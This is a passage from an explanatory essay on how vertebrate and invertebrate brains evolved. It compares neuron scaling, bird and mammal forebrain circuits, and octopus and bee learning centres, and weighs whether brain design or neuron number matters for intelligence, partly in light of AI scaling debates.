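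The team placed these species on a dated family tree and searched it for branches where the relation between brain mass and neuron number had changed. In their model, a lineage's neuron number drifts at random but tends to return to the value given by its group's scaling rule. Over millions of steps, a program added and removed changes of rule anywhere on the tree, without any branches chosen in advance, and recorded how often the histories that fit the data included a change on each branch. The researchers accepted a change only if its probability was above 70 per cent and it affected more than three of the species. They then retested each accepted change with a regression that allows for relatedness between species.

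Researchers found four major shifts in the relationship between neuron number and brain mass over more than 300 million years of evolution. Two were on the branches leading to mammals and to birds. The third was in core land birds, a group that includes hawks, owls, falcons, parrots and songbirds such as crows. The fourth was in anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes, including humans). The shifts produced three levels of neuron number for a given brain mass. Reptiles had the fewest neurons, most birds and mammals had more, and core land birds and anthropoids had the most.

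The first two shifts were very large. On average, a mammal has about 20 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same body mass, and a bird about 21 times as many, because mammal and bird brains are larger and more densely packed with neurons. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons, while a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram songbird, has 164 million. Most of the additional neurons are in the cerebellum. In core land birds, however, the later increase was confined to the telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that contains the pallium and most of the basal ganglia.

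These results partly confirm Herculano-Houzel's account. Monkeys and apes do follow a different rule from rodents, even after allowing for relatedness between species. But SAPIENS dates the change to the earliest primates, more than 60 million years ago, whereas Kverková and colleagues place it later, on the branch leading to monkeys and apes. Their sample had only 11 primates, so the date is uncertain. Their analysis also didn't single out insectivores, whose exponent near 1 had come from just five species.

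Kverková and colleagues conclude from the small number of shifts that strong constraints limit how neuron numbers evolve. The necessary mutations may be rare, in which case denser neuron packing was hard for evolution to discover, and a lineage might go a very long time without it. Alternatively, suitable mutations may arise often but rarely benefit the animal, because it can't get enough energy to run more neurons.

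The pattern of the shifts slightly favours the energy explanation. All four occurred in lineages that are now warm-blooded, and none occurred within the reptiles. That could be chance, since reptiles were 110 of the 251 species, and if each shift were equally likely to fall on the line leading to any species, all four would miss the reptiles about one time in ten. The naked mole-rat, a mammal with a low metabolic rate and poor control of its body temperature, provides a second clue. The density of neurons in its telencephalon is about as low as a reptile's. Its ancestors had the mammalian rule, so the density probably fell when the animal's way of life no longer supported a higher one.

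Four changes is also a minimum, because the method can't detect changes that were small, occurred in groups with few sampled species, or occurred in lineages that died out. Kverková and colleagues expect that more data may reveal others. Hardly any neuron counts exist for fish and amphibians.

Birds and mammals reached the middle level separately, and core land birds and anthropoids later reached the highest level separately, with differently organised forebrains. Because each level was reached twice in such different brains, reaching it is unlikely to have required one extraordinary accident, although all these animals inherited the older vertebrate parts of the brain from a common ancestor. The highest level was not enough for human-level intelligence, since hawks and marmosets have it too.

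### Sutskever's plot

In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued at the AI conference NeurIPS that the usual way of improving language models, training larger ones on more internet text, would run out of data. To show that a trend can change, he displayed a graph of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic scales. Mammals in general and non-human primates lay along lines of similar slope, while hominids, by which he meant humans and their extinct relatives, lay along a steeper one. Sutskever took this as a precedent for biology finding a different kind of scaling, and suggested that AI researchers might find one too.

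On such a graph, the slope is the exponent *b* in the rule that brain mass equals a constant times body mass to the power *b*. SAPIENS gives *b* as about two-thirds for mammals. Early human relatives had brains of roughly 450 grams and bodies of about 40 kilograms, compared with about 1,350 grams and 60 kilograms in modern humans. The brain tripled while the body grew by half, so *b* is log 3 divided by log 1.5, or about 2.7. This can't be a general rule of growth, because a person twice as heavy as average would then have a brain about six times as large. If body mass had not changed, the line would have been vertical.

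The steep slope therefore shows that brains in the human line grew without a matching growth in bodies. That unusual change needs an explanation, which might be better food, stronger selection for intelligence or a genetic change. But the slope is not evidence of a new brain architecture. Sutskever's graph included no neuron counts or measure of intelligence, and by Herculano-Houzel's figures, human brains still have about as many neurons as expected for primate brains of their size.

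In her chapter, Herculano-Houzel notes that the exponent relating brain size to body size in primates depends heavily on which species researchers include, while the exponent relating brain mass to number of neurons does not. She suspects that the great apes distort the brain-body comparison because they evolved unusually large bodies. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, Neanderthals and modern humans reached their high brain-to-body ratios by different evolutionary routes. A single line fitted through the hominids hides this difference.

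Sutskever's broader point holds despite these objections, because a long-standing biological trend did change in one lineage. The graph can't show whether this change came from a better design or from more resources put into the old one.

### New architecture or cheaper growth

Patel's character described the primate brain as a more scalable architecture, while Cannell described the same difference as a matter of settings. The exponents don't show which description is right, because they measure only how the number of neurons packed into a brain changes with its size.

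The best argument for calling it architecture is the wiring. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas, who works with Herculano-Houzel, told SAPIENS that rodents with larger brains seem to grow longer fibres to keep distant parts connected. An agouti, a large rodent, has eight times as many cortical neurons as a mouse but 77 times as much white matter, the tissue made of long-distance fibres. A capuchin monkey has eight times as many cortical neurons as a galago, a small primate, but only 11 times as much white matter.

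Kaas thinks primates manage this by leaving long-distance communication to a small minority of neurons, which do grow, while the rest communicate with their neighbours. Herculano-Houzel's chapter supports part of this. In primates, the number of cortical neurons connected through the white matter grows only as the total number of cortical neurons to the power 0.841. A cortex with ten times as many neurons therefore has about seven times as many with long-distance connections, and their share falls by almost a third.

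Local wiring may also let the cortex divide into more specialised areas. SAPIENS reports about 40 areas in every rodent from mouse to capybara, but about 100 in galagos, 170 in marmosets, 270 in macaques and 360 in humans. If those counts are right, larger primate brains have more areas as well as more neurons. However, counts vary a good deal with the method, and Bertrand and Krubitzer's figures are lower for both rats and humans.

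However, one small change in development could produce all of this. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas propose that the mammals before primates followed something like the rodent rule, and that a later change nearly stopped neurons from getting larger as their number in the cortex increased. The change would have made little difference in the small brains of the first primates, and it need not have altered the cortex's layers or its way of learning. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* suggests an even simpler mechanism for the growth in neuron number, in which monkeys and apes gained more and more copies of one short stretch of protein-coding DNA. This is still a hypothesis, but evolution could adjust the number of copies much like a setting.

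Changing the number of neurons is evidently easier than changing the rule that relates it to brain size. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* found that breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains changed their number of neurons to match. Breeders can do this within a few generations, while Kverková and colleagues found only four major changes in neuron packing among all the amniotes. A setting like neuron packing can still be hard to change if it affects many parts of the brain at once.

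Packing neurons more densely makes a brain lighter and shortens the distances signals have to travel. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 35 kilograms, more than 20 times as much as a human brain, and signals would have to travel almost three times as far to cross it. The two brains would use about the same amount of energy, however, by Herculano-Houzel's fixed energy budget per neuron.

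The solution is again to compare animals with similar numbers of neurons. An owl monkey has about 1.5 billion neurons and a capybara 1.6 billion, although more of the monkey's are in its cortex. If the way primate brains pack neurons only reduces the resources needed to add more, a primate should be about as capable as another animal with the same number of neurons both overall and in the cortex. If the local wiring also improves how the brain works, the primate should do better. This comparison depends on whether neuron numbers predict intelligence at all.

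The primate change is probably architectural, since it affects how neurons connect, but it is modest and may have needed few mutations. It is better evidence for the view of Patel's character than for the view that the mammalian plan was the crucial discovery. Rodents also have the mammalian plan, but a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would be impossibly heavy. Core land birds evolved neurons packed as densely as a monkey's without a neocortex, although no bird has anywhere near as many neurons as a human.

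## Intelligence without a neocortex in birds, octopuses and bees

Crows, parrots, octopuses and bees all learn without a neocortex. The more intelligent they are, and the less of their brain they inherited from an ancestor they share with mammals, the stronger the evidence that general intelligence does not require the mammalian brain architecture.

### A forebrain made of clusters

Most of a mammal's pallium is a layered sheet, while most of a bird's consists of clusters of neurons. The largest region of the bird pallium is the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a mass of tissue below the fluid-filled cavity on each side of the forebrain. Zaremba (2025) describes its three main parts in *Development and Evolution of Pallial Cell Types and Structures in Amniotes*. The nidopallium receives signals from the senses and contains areas that combine them. The mesopallium communicates mainly with other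 parts of the forebrain, and the arcopallium sends commands to the rest of the brain. The hyperpallium lies above the DVR and has its own circuits for vision and touch. In the same position, lizards and turtles have a thin, three-layered cortex, and mammals have the neocortex.

The most prominent clusters in a mammal's forebrain belong to the basal ganglia. Around 1900 the German anatomist Ludwig Edinger and his followers therefore mistook nearly the whole bird forebrain for enlarged basal ganglia, which they regarded as a seat of instinct. They gave its regions names ending in "striatum", after the largest part of the basal ganglia, and specialists did not replace these names until 2004. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, anatomists came to see much of bird behaviour as reflexive. Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains at Ruhr University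 Bochum, told the magazine that the old view implied that "what a mammal can learn easily, a bird will never learn".

In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains and found a circuit in the DVR much like that of the neocortex. In both, input neurons receive signals from the thalamus and pass them to integrator neurons, which combine them with other signals. Output neurons send the result out of the pallium. In the neocortex the input neurons are mainly in layer 4, the integrators in layers 2 and 3, and the output neurons in layers 5 and 6, while in the DVR the three types are in separate clusters. Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor.

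Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, reached the opposite conclusion a few decades later by studying embryos. The neocortex grows from the upper part of the embryonic pallium, while the DVR grows from the side and lower parts. In mammals, the lower part mostly produces the cortex for smell and some of the amygdala. Puelles inferred that the two structures had evolved separately and that their similar circuits were therefore convergent, not homologous (inherited from a common ancestor) as Karten believed.

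If Karten was right, the circuit evolved once, at least 320 million years ago, and clever birds show only that it can work without six layers. It would look much less like a lucky accident if Puelles was right and it evolved at least twice.

Later work on the fine wiring showed an even closer resemblance. Martin Stacho, Güntürkün and others (2020) followed nerve fibres through the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls, using tracers that travel along the fibres and polarised-light imaging, which shows the direction they run. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose explain in *Why birds are smart* that the fibres cross at right angles and form layers and columns, with much the same circuit repeated in the areas for each sense. These areas make up more than half of the pallium's volume. The circuits are nearly identical in pigeons and owls, which are only distantly related.

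The bird layer that receives signals from the thalamus gets heavy feedback from other layers, while layer 4 of the mammalian neocortex gets little. The columns in the DVR also have no output layer of their own and send their results out through the arcopallium. More importantly, the layers and columns occur only in the sensory areas. The areas that combine information and control movement, including those most important for a bird's reasoning, are arranged in clusters.

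### When and where the neurons form

In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that compared the brain cells of birds and mammals. In one of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues examined how sensory circuits develop. They injected embryos with EdU, a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. A neuron that forms soon after the injection keeps the label for life, so the researchers could see where the neurons from each stage ended up. They injected chicks on day 4, 6 or 8 of development and geckos on day 7, 11 or 15, and compared the results with the well-known order in which neurons form in mice.

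| Circuit | Part of the embryonic pallium | Neurons that form first |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | upper | output |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | upper | output |
| Chick hyperpallium | upper | no fixed order |
| Gecko DVR | lower | input |
| Chick DVR | lower | input |

The three stations of the circuit therefore form in a different order in the DVR from that in the neocortex. The founding cells also differ. One founding cell in a mouse can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the cortical circuit, while a chick needs founding cells in at least two separate places to produce those of the DVR circuit. (Excitatory neurons make the cells they contact more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to.)

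Rueda-Alaña and colleagues then measured which genes were active in 3,123 early-forming neurons from chicks and 3,634 from mice. When they pooled equal numbers of cells and sorted them by similarity, the excitatory neurons fell into six groups, four of which came almost entirely from one species. The inhibitory neurons fell into four groups, each with a good mix of cells from both species. Birds and mammals seem to have inherited the same inhibitory neurons but to build the rest of the circuit from different cells.

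This is good evidence for convergence, but it depends on the assumption that an inherited circuit would still develop in the inherited way. That assumption could fail because evolution can change how an organ grows while preserving its adult form. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't rule out common ancestry, but they consider separate origins the simpler explanation, partly because nobody has confirmed such a circuit in fish or amphibians. The gecko results are tentative because they come from only two or three embryos per stage, too few for statistical tests. They also complicate the case for convergence. A gecko's dorsal cortex develops in roughly the mammalian order, so geckos and mammals may have inherited part of that developmental program while birds lost it.

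### What birds and mammals inherited

The second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (which began as a draft by Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024), catalogued the cells of the whole chicken pallium. The researchers measured gene activity in 91,829 cells from adult chickens and compared them with cells from mice and green anole lizards. Nearly every type of inhibitory neuron in the chicken had a clear match in the mouse, though not always in the same place. One type, characteristic of a small cluster in the mouse amygdala, occurs throughout the chicken pallium. Excitatory neurons in the region around the hippocampus also matched well.

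Excitatory neurons elsewhere had changed much more. Most of those in the hyperpallium and nidopallium had no close counterpart in mammals, but those in the mesopallium resembled neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex, which neither Karten's theory nor Puelles's had predicted. Zaremba and colleagues also found that some neurons of the hyperpallium and nidopallium start out in separate parts of the embryo and become more alike late in development. A neuron's place of origin therefore doesn't fully determine what it becomes, which weakens Puelles's method as well as Karten's conclusion.

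Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) carried out the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*. They compared enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that help switch on genes in particular cell types. The researchers trained deep-learning models to recognise the sequence patterns typical of each cell type's enhancers, then looked for the same patterns in other species. The patterns for inhibitory neurons were very similar in chickens and mammals. The similarity varied more among excitatory neurons, and the mesopallium was again the part of the bird brain most similar to the deep layers of the neocortex. Quanta Magazine reports that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that guides the development of the neocortex or the DVR.

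Specialists drew different conclusions about the old dispute. Maria Tosches, who studies vertebrate brain development at Columbia University, told the magazine that Puelles was right. Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's ideas. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the first study and collaborated on the second, said Puelles and Karten were both right. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same thing, because the circuit as a whole probably evolved twice but many of its components did not.

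Birds and mammals inherited a pallium with its main divisions, inhibitory neurons, the neurons of the hippocampus and some of the DNA that controls growth. They may also have inherited an early DVR. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* compares a turtle with a gecko and reports that features of the DVR are similar enough in the two to have been present in the ancestor of all amniotes. Birds and mammals expanded different parts of this shared forebrain and separately evolved similar circuits. Having these parts in common may have made it more likely that such circuits would evolve a second time.

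These studies are about how neural circuits evolved, mainly those that process sensory signals. The only bird studied was the chicken, which is generally considered less intelligent than crows. The studies make it likely that evolution produced cortex-like wiring more than once, but the magazine's headline claim that intelligence evolved twice also needs evidence about behaviour.

### Ravens and apes on the same tests

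The most direct comparison is in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, by Simone Pika and colleagues. They adapted the tasks that Herrmann and colleagues had given to chimpanzees and orangutans, and tested eight ravens that had been hand-raised from the age of three weeks. The ravens answered by pointing or pecking with their beaks.

The nine physical tasks included tracking a treat hidden under one of three cups while the experimenter swapped them, and choosing an intact string over a cut one to pull in a peanut. In one of the six social tasks, a raven could use a person's pointing to find food. Each bird took the tests at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age, except one that stopped cooperating in the second round. Scores hardly changed with age. Pika and colleagues think this suggests that ravens develop quickly, though tests too coarse to detect improvement would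 give the same result.

The ravens did clearly worse than the apes on the spatial tasks. In the paper's statistical model, a chimpanzee's estimated odds of choosing correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 4.5 times a raven's, and an orangutan's were about 2.5 times. On the tasks about quantity, causes, communication and other people's intentions, the estimated odds also favoured the apes, but only by factors of 1.1 to 1.7. On the three tasks for which the researchers could not calculate a chance score, the species did not differ significantly.

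"Parallel" is therefore a fair description of most of the results, but "equal" would be too strong. Eight birds from four pairs of siblings are too few to rule out moderate differences. Pika and colleagues report that the gap between the species varied significantly with the type of task, but the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of the task labels are also overstated. The theory-of-mind tasks tested whether a bird looks up when a person does and whether it picks the cup that a person is trying to reach or open, skills that Pika and colleagues themselves describe as precursors of an understanding of other minds.

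A different team gave similar tests to four parrot species, which scored at chance on all the physical and social scales, even though parrots do well in many other experiments. The parrots worked with people who had not raised them, whereas the two people who worked with the ravens had raised them. If familiarity with the tester can change scores that much, the battery is a poor basis for ranking species. Schmitt and colleagues had also found that it did not separate monkeys from apes.

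Other experiments test more demanding abilities one at a time. Güntürkün and colleagues describe ravens that turned down a small immediate reward for a tool or token, which the ravens used the next day to get a larger reward. New Caledonian crows can plan a sequence of steps with tools that are out of sight. In Sydney, cockatoos learned to open household rubbish bins, and the habit spread through 44 suburbs as birds copied one another. Their technique differed from place to place.

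This evidence doesn't prove that ravens match chimpanzees, but a bird doesn't have to match an ape to be generally intelligent. Ravens evidently learn to solve many different kinds of problems, from comparing quantities to planning for the next day, and they did nearly as well as the apes on most of a test battery designed for apes and children.

### Four features that clever birds and mammals share

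If the neocortex isn't necessary for intelligence, some more general feature of the brain might be. Güntürkün and colleagues looked for features that evolved separately in clever birds and mammals, reasoning that they would be unlikely to evolve twice if there were easy alternatives. They propose four such features, which they call "hard to replace".

One is a large number of associative neurons in the pallium, which lie between the senses and the muscles and combine information. Ravens have about 1.2 billion neurons in the whole pallium, compared with 7.4 billion in a chimpanzee. But crows have roughly as many associative neurons as a chimpanzee has in its prefrontal cortex. Güntürkün and colleagues admit that this comparison favors crows, because chimpanzees also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

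Birds also have a region that functions like the prefrontal cortex, the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), at the back of the forebrain. Like the prefrontal cortex, it connects with all the associative regions and with those that prepare movement. Its neurons respond to abstract rules and to categories, such as long and short or particular numbers of items. Because the NCL belongs to the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) and the prefrontal cortex to the neocortex, Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that the two regions evolved separately.

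The third feature is a dense supply of fibres that release dopamine, found in both of these regions and in the associative areas more generally. Dopamine is a chemical that helps to signal whether an action has succeeded, and this signal lets an animal learn which information matters for its current task.

The last feature is a flexible form of working memory, the ability to hold information for a short time and use it. When a monkey or a crow has to remember a picture for a few seconds, some neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex or the crow's NCL stay more active during the delay. On single trials this activity comes in short bursts, though it looks steady when averaged over many trials. Bursts at one frequency occur when the animal stores new items, and lower-frequency bursts seem to control which items get in. Researchers have found this pattern in monkeys and crows.

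Together the four features form a design more abstract than the neocortex: a large associative network, a control region within it, a reward signal that reaches both, and a temporary store. This design resembles what Cannell described as a universal learning machine, and parts of it would apply to a modern computer as well as to a brain.

Güntürkün and colleagues call their list speculative, and there are good reasons to doubt that all four features are required. Two groups of animals can share a feature because intelligence needs it, because both inherited the tendency to evolve it, or by coincidence. Crocodiles also have a small NCL with a dense supply of dopamine, so the region probably evolved before birds did. Clever birds and clever mammals are also both warm-blooded, and Güntürkün and colleagues mention birds' high body temperature as a possible addition to the list.

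Pigeons have an NCL, dopamine in the right places and neurons that stay active during a delay, yet they need far more practice than crows to learn an abstract rule and are worse at applying it to new material. Crows differ from pigeons most clearly in their number of associative neurons. If that holds up, the design may be widespread among birds, and the difference between slow and quick learners may be mostly a matter of scale, which would support Cannell's view more than Ruthenis's. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest comparing the wiring of clever and less clever species within one group, which would test this more directly than comparing birds with mammals.

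Differences between clever birds and clever mammals also show which features of the mammalian brain intelligence does not require. In mammals, the hippocampus sends signals to the prefrontal cortex, and the two interact during sleep to stabilise memories. Birds lack this connection, and researchers have not found in birds the brain rhythms that accompany the process in mammals. Yet birds that store food have excellent memories and need their hippocampus to find what they have hidden. So although this arrangement is useful to mammals, long-term memory can also work without it.

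### A mouse with disordered layers

A mutant mouse can be used to test how important layers are within mammals. In a normal embryo, each wave of new cortical neurons moves past the earlier ones, so the last to form end up nearest the surface. A protein called reelin guides this movement. Reeler mice lack it, and their cortical neurons end up in disordered layers that are roughly upside down. In a normal mammal, Cajal–Retzius cells at the surface of the cortex supply much of the reelin. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found no such cells in the chick's pallium.

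Many neurons in a reeler mouse still connect to their usual targets. Fibres from the thalamus reach the correct type of cell even when it is misplaced, and neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles much as they do in normal mice. Pielecka-Fortuna and colleagues (2015) found that the map of the visual field on the surface of the cortex was also nearly normal. When the researchers closed one eye for several days, the reeler cortex adapted, even at an age when the cortex of normal mice no longer did.

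Neat layers are therefore unnecessary for much of what the sensory cortex does. It is harder to determine whether they matter for more complex learning, because reeler mice also have a severely underdeveloped cerebellum and can barely walk straight. Imai and colleagues (2017) avoided that problem by removing a gene that neurons need to respond to reelin, but only in the upper forebrain. These mice had a normal cerebellum but were overactive and did worse on a test of working memory. In people, mutations that disable the reelin gene cause severe intellectual disability, along with a smooth cortex and a very small cerebellum. Neither result isolates the effect of layering, because reelin also affects how synapses work.

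The reeler mouse has the cell types and most of the connections of a neocortex, but not the normal layered arrangement. Birds have a similar circuit with mostly different excitatory cells. Both cases suggest that the pattern of connections matters more than the layers. Layers may still make a large brain easier to build, for example by shortening fibres or making growth more orderly.

### A memory network in the octopus

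Octopuses are a broader test than birds, because they did not inherit the older vertebrate plan.

A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than twice as many as a rat. Roughly two-thirds are in the arms, and most of the rest are in the two large lobes behind the eyes. The central brain has about 40 to 50 million. More than half of these are in the vertical lobe, at the top of the brain, which octopuses need for some kinds of learning and memory.

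The octopus's vertical lobe has a simple plan. About 1.8 million fibres carry in signals that have already passed through the visual and touch systems. These fibres connect to some 25 million very small neurons, which in turn connect to only about 65,000 large output neurons. Spreading signals over so many cells gives each experience a more distinctive pattern of activity, so the octopus can learn about one object without changing what it knows about a similar one. The connections from the incoming fibres to the small neurons strengthen after intense activity and can stay stronger for many hours. Synapses in the mammalian hippocampus strengthen in a similar way, though the chemistry differs in important respects.

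Shomrat, Zarrella and colleagues (2008) tested whether octopuses use this strengthening to form memories. In one group, they electrically stimulated the vertical lobe until its synapses could strengthen no further. In a second group, they cut the lobe's incoming fibres, and a control group had an operation without either treatment. They then presented each octopus with a red ball, which octopuses normally attack, and gave the animal a mild shock whenever it attacked.

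All the groups learned to leave the ball alone during training, although the stimulated octopuses learned faster and those with cut fibres learned more slowly. The next day, both treated groups remembered the lesson less well than the controls. So the vertical lobe is important for long-term memory, but the behaviour during training must also depend on other parts of the brain. The design is strong because it tested two very different kinds of interference, overloading the synapses and disconnecting them, and both harmed long-term memory.

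However, learning to avoid a ball is not general intelligence. Octopuses also open jars, solve puzzle boxes and escape from tanks, which suggests that their learning is flexible, but most of the evidence comes from separate experiments that each test one skill, often with a handful of animals. This evidence supports Cannell's claim that evolution built a capable learning system from different structures, but it gives less support to his placing octopuses alongside birds and apes. Octopuses' lack of culture is also weak evidence about their brains, because their lives are short and mostly solitary.

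### Learning a rule with a million neurons

A honeybee has slightly under a million neurons, about 1/500 as many as an octopus. More than a third are in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures named for their shape. Each mushroom body has about 170,000 small neurons called Kenyon cells, which receive signals from a much smaller number of input neurons and pass them to a few hundred output neurons. Dopamine and related chemicals carry reward and punishment signals to the mushroom bodies. This arrangement strikingly resembles that of the octopus's vertical lobe.

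Giurfa, Zhang and colleagues (2001) tested whether bees could learn a rule and apply it to new things. Each bee flew past a coloured panel at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze, then chose between two arms marked with different colours. Only the arm that matched the entrance held sugar water. Once the bees had learned this, the researchers replaced the colours with patterns of black and white stripes. The bees chose the matching arm more often than chance, though they had never been rewarded for choosing either pattern. Bees trained on smells could apply the rule to colours, and another group learned to choose the arm that did not match.

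Because the bees succeeded with new patterns, and even with a different sense, they can't just have memorised which colour led to sugar. Giurfa and colleagues concluded that bees can learn the concepts of sameness and difference. Cope, Barron and colleagues (2018) later showed that a simple computer model of the mushroom body can learn the same task. Its simulated neurons respond less strongly to something they have just encountered, and the model learns to approach or avoid whatever produces the weaker response. Bees may therefore solve the problem without anything a person would call a concept, or a useful concept of sameness may need far less machinery than most people assume.

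Some learning in bees depends on the mushroom bodies. When Devaud, Papouin and colleagues (2015) numbed the mushroom bodies with an anaesthetic, bees could still learn that one smell brought sugar and another did not. They could not learn that either of two smells brought sugar on its own but the mixture did not, a problem that requires treating a combination as different from its parts. Mammals also need additional brain regions for such problems.

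Some biologists think these learning centres have a common origin. Tomer, Denes and colleagues (2010) mapped gene activity in larvae of the marine ragworm *Platynereis* and found that its developing mushroom bodies use a combination of genes much like that in the developing vertebrate pallium. They proposed that both structures descend from a small centre that combined sensory signals in the last common ancestor of worms, insects and vertebrates. If so, the bee's mushroom bodies would be distantly related to the pallium, and the bee would be a less independent example of intelligence than it seems.

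Other biologists object that embryos reuse the same genes in many organs, so similar gene activity can't by itself establish a common origin. Martín-Durán and colleagues (2018) compared several groups of simple marine animals and concluded that nerve cords had evolved more than once, which makes an elaborate nervous system in the common ancestor less likely. They studied nerve cords rather than mushroom bodies, so their work bears on the dispute only indirectly. The octopus's vertical lobe is a clearer case of separate evolution. Nautiluses, the surviving cephalopods most distantly related to octopuses, have no distinct vertical lobe, so the lobe probably evolved within the cephalopods, unless nautiluses lost theirs.

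Even if Tomer and colleagues are right, the common ancestor would have had only a rudimentary centre, perhaps with a few hundred neurons. The growth from there to a bee's mushroom bodies or a raven's pallium happened separately. The lineages would share only an early way of linking signals with outcomes, which is far less than the mammalian brain architecture.

### Which claims the animals rule out

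Ravens are a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires a neocortex, although the same claim about human-level intelligence remains untested. It is reasonable to call a bird's pallium equivalent to a neocortex because their circuits are similar, but this implies that evolution did not have to discover the mammalian architecture. General intelligence would then require only a certain kind of associative network, which can consist of layers or clusters.

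Evidence from octopuses and bees weakens the claim that broad intelligence requires the older vertebrate brain plan, but does not refute it. These animals show that a lineage without a pallium can evolve an effective learning centre, and that even a very small one can learn a rule and apply it to new material. Neither has passed as wide a range of tests as ravens or apes, however, so broad intelligence may still require the vertebrate plan.

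The evidence also counts against the idea that the mammalian design was extraordinarily hard to find, at least for the evolution from the first amniotes to animals like apes and ravens. Mammals and birds both made that transition, using different parts of the forebrain. If evolution had to take a nearly impossible step, it more likely came earlier, in the origin of neurons or of the vertebrate forebrain, or later, in the change that gave one lineage of apes language and cumulative culture.

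## Whether neuron numbers predict intelligence

If scale matters more than design, a monkey and a parrot with the same number of neurons should be about equally intelligent, even though their forebrains have different layouts. Biologists have tested versions of this prediction on primates, birds and whales, and have debated whether it holds for dinosaurs. Their answers depend heavily on which neurons they count and what they accept as a sign of intelligence.

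### Measures of brain capacity

Brain mass is the easiest measure to obtain, but it puts cows level with chimpanzees. In 1973 the psychologist Harry Jerison popularised a correction for body size, the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for a mammal of its weight:

EQ = *E* / (0.12 × *P*²ᐟ³)

*E* is brain mass and *P* is body mass, both in grams. A 65-kilogram person with a 1,350-gram brain has an EQ of about 7. The measure works less well for other primates. A 3-kilogram capuchin monkey with a 52-gram brain has an EQ of 2.1, while a 120-kilogram gorilla with a 500-gram brain has an EQ of only 1.7. Yet great apes generally do better than monkeys when researchers combine the results of many laboratory tests. EQ can also rise in a lineage because bodies get smaller. DeCasien, Barton and Higham, in *Understanding the human brain*, point out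 that marmosets and their close relatives have large brains for their size because their bodies shrank faster than their brains.

Counting all the neurons in the brain solves the problem of the cow, but an elephant has three times as many neurons as a human. Most researchers who work with neuron counts therefore count only the neurons in the pallium, which in mammals means the cortex.

The neuroscientists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke favour a broader measure, information-processing capacity, which combines the number of cortical neurons with how closely they are packed and how fast their fibres carry signals. This is reasonable, since neurons that are close together can exchange signals sooner. But a measure with several components is easier to adjust until it ranks animals as people expect.

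Within one group of animals, most of these measures rise together. A larger monkey brain has more neurons in total and more in the cortex, so a correlation with intelligence among monkeys can't show which measure matters. Species in which the measures diverge, such as parrots, elephants and whales, are more informative.

### The difficulty of comparing intelligence

Intelligence tests can favour a species for reasons unrelated to intelligence. For example, an animal with poor eyesight may lose track of a hidden treat even if it reasons well.

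The tests also may not measure a single ability. When species that do well on one test tend to do well on others, researchers often calculate a common factor and call it general intelligence. DeCasien and colleagues object that scores can rise and fall together without a single underlying ability, because each brain network contributes to several skills and each skill affects several tests. They add that the usual statistical method produces a leading factor from any set of scores, so researchers must first check that the scores are more closely related than expected by chance.

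The best evidence for a common factor comes from primates. AI Impacts describes a study by Simon Reader and colleagues (2011), who counted published reports of tool use, social learning and similar behaviour in different primates. Primates with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many of the others, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.7 with a ranking based on laboratory tests. This means each ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the other, which is good agreement for two very different methods.

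### Two monkeys and two parrots

In a 2019 AI Impacts study, Tegan McCaslin compared birds with primates directly. She chose two pairs, each a monkey and a parrot with nearly equal numbers of neurons in the whole brain. The squirrel monkey has 3.2 billion and the blue-and-yellow macaw 3.1 billion, while the owl monkey has 1.5 billion and the grey parrot 1.6 billion. The squirrel monkey and the macaw should perform best if neuron numbers matter most, while the two monkeys should perform best if primates have a much better brain design.

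No common set of laboratory tests existed for these animals, so McCaslin searched journals for reports of their natural behaviour. She left out anything that involved training or contact with people, and included other species of the same genus to get enough material. She then summarised each animal's behaviour in each category and, where she could, removed details that would identify it as a bird or a monkey. In the final survey, 104 people recruited online rated how cognitively complex the behaviour seemed. McCaslin analysed the answers of the 77 who had understood the instructions.

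The table gives the differences between average ratings. A positive number means the animal named first scored higher, and an asterisk marks a difference that would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

| Category | Squirrel monkey minus macaw | Owl monkey minus grey parrot | Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | Macaw minus grey parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.1 | none (neither used tools) | 3.7* | 3.6* |
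| Navigation and shelter | 1.0* | 1.0* | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Social dynamics | −0.8 | −0.9* | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Care of young | 0.1 | no data | no data | −0.4 |

The first two columns of numbers compare different designs at the same scale, and the last two compare different scales within one design. Monkeys did better at navigation and birds did better socially, by similar amounts in both pairs, and neither design was better overall. Scale made a very large difference to tool use, which the raters considered the most important category, so the two large-brained animals scored higher when McCaslin weighted the categories by importance.

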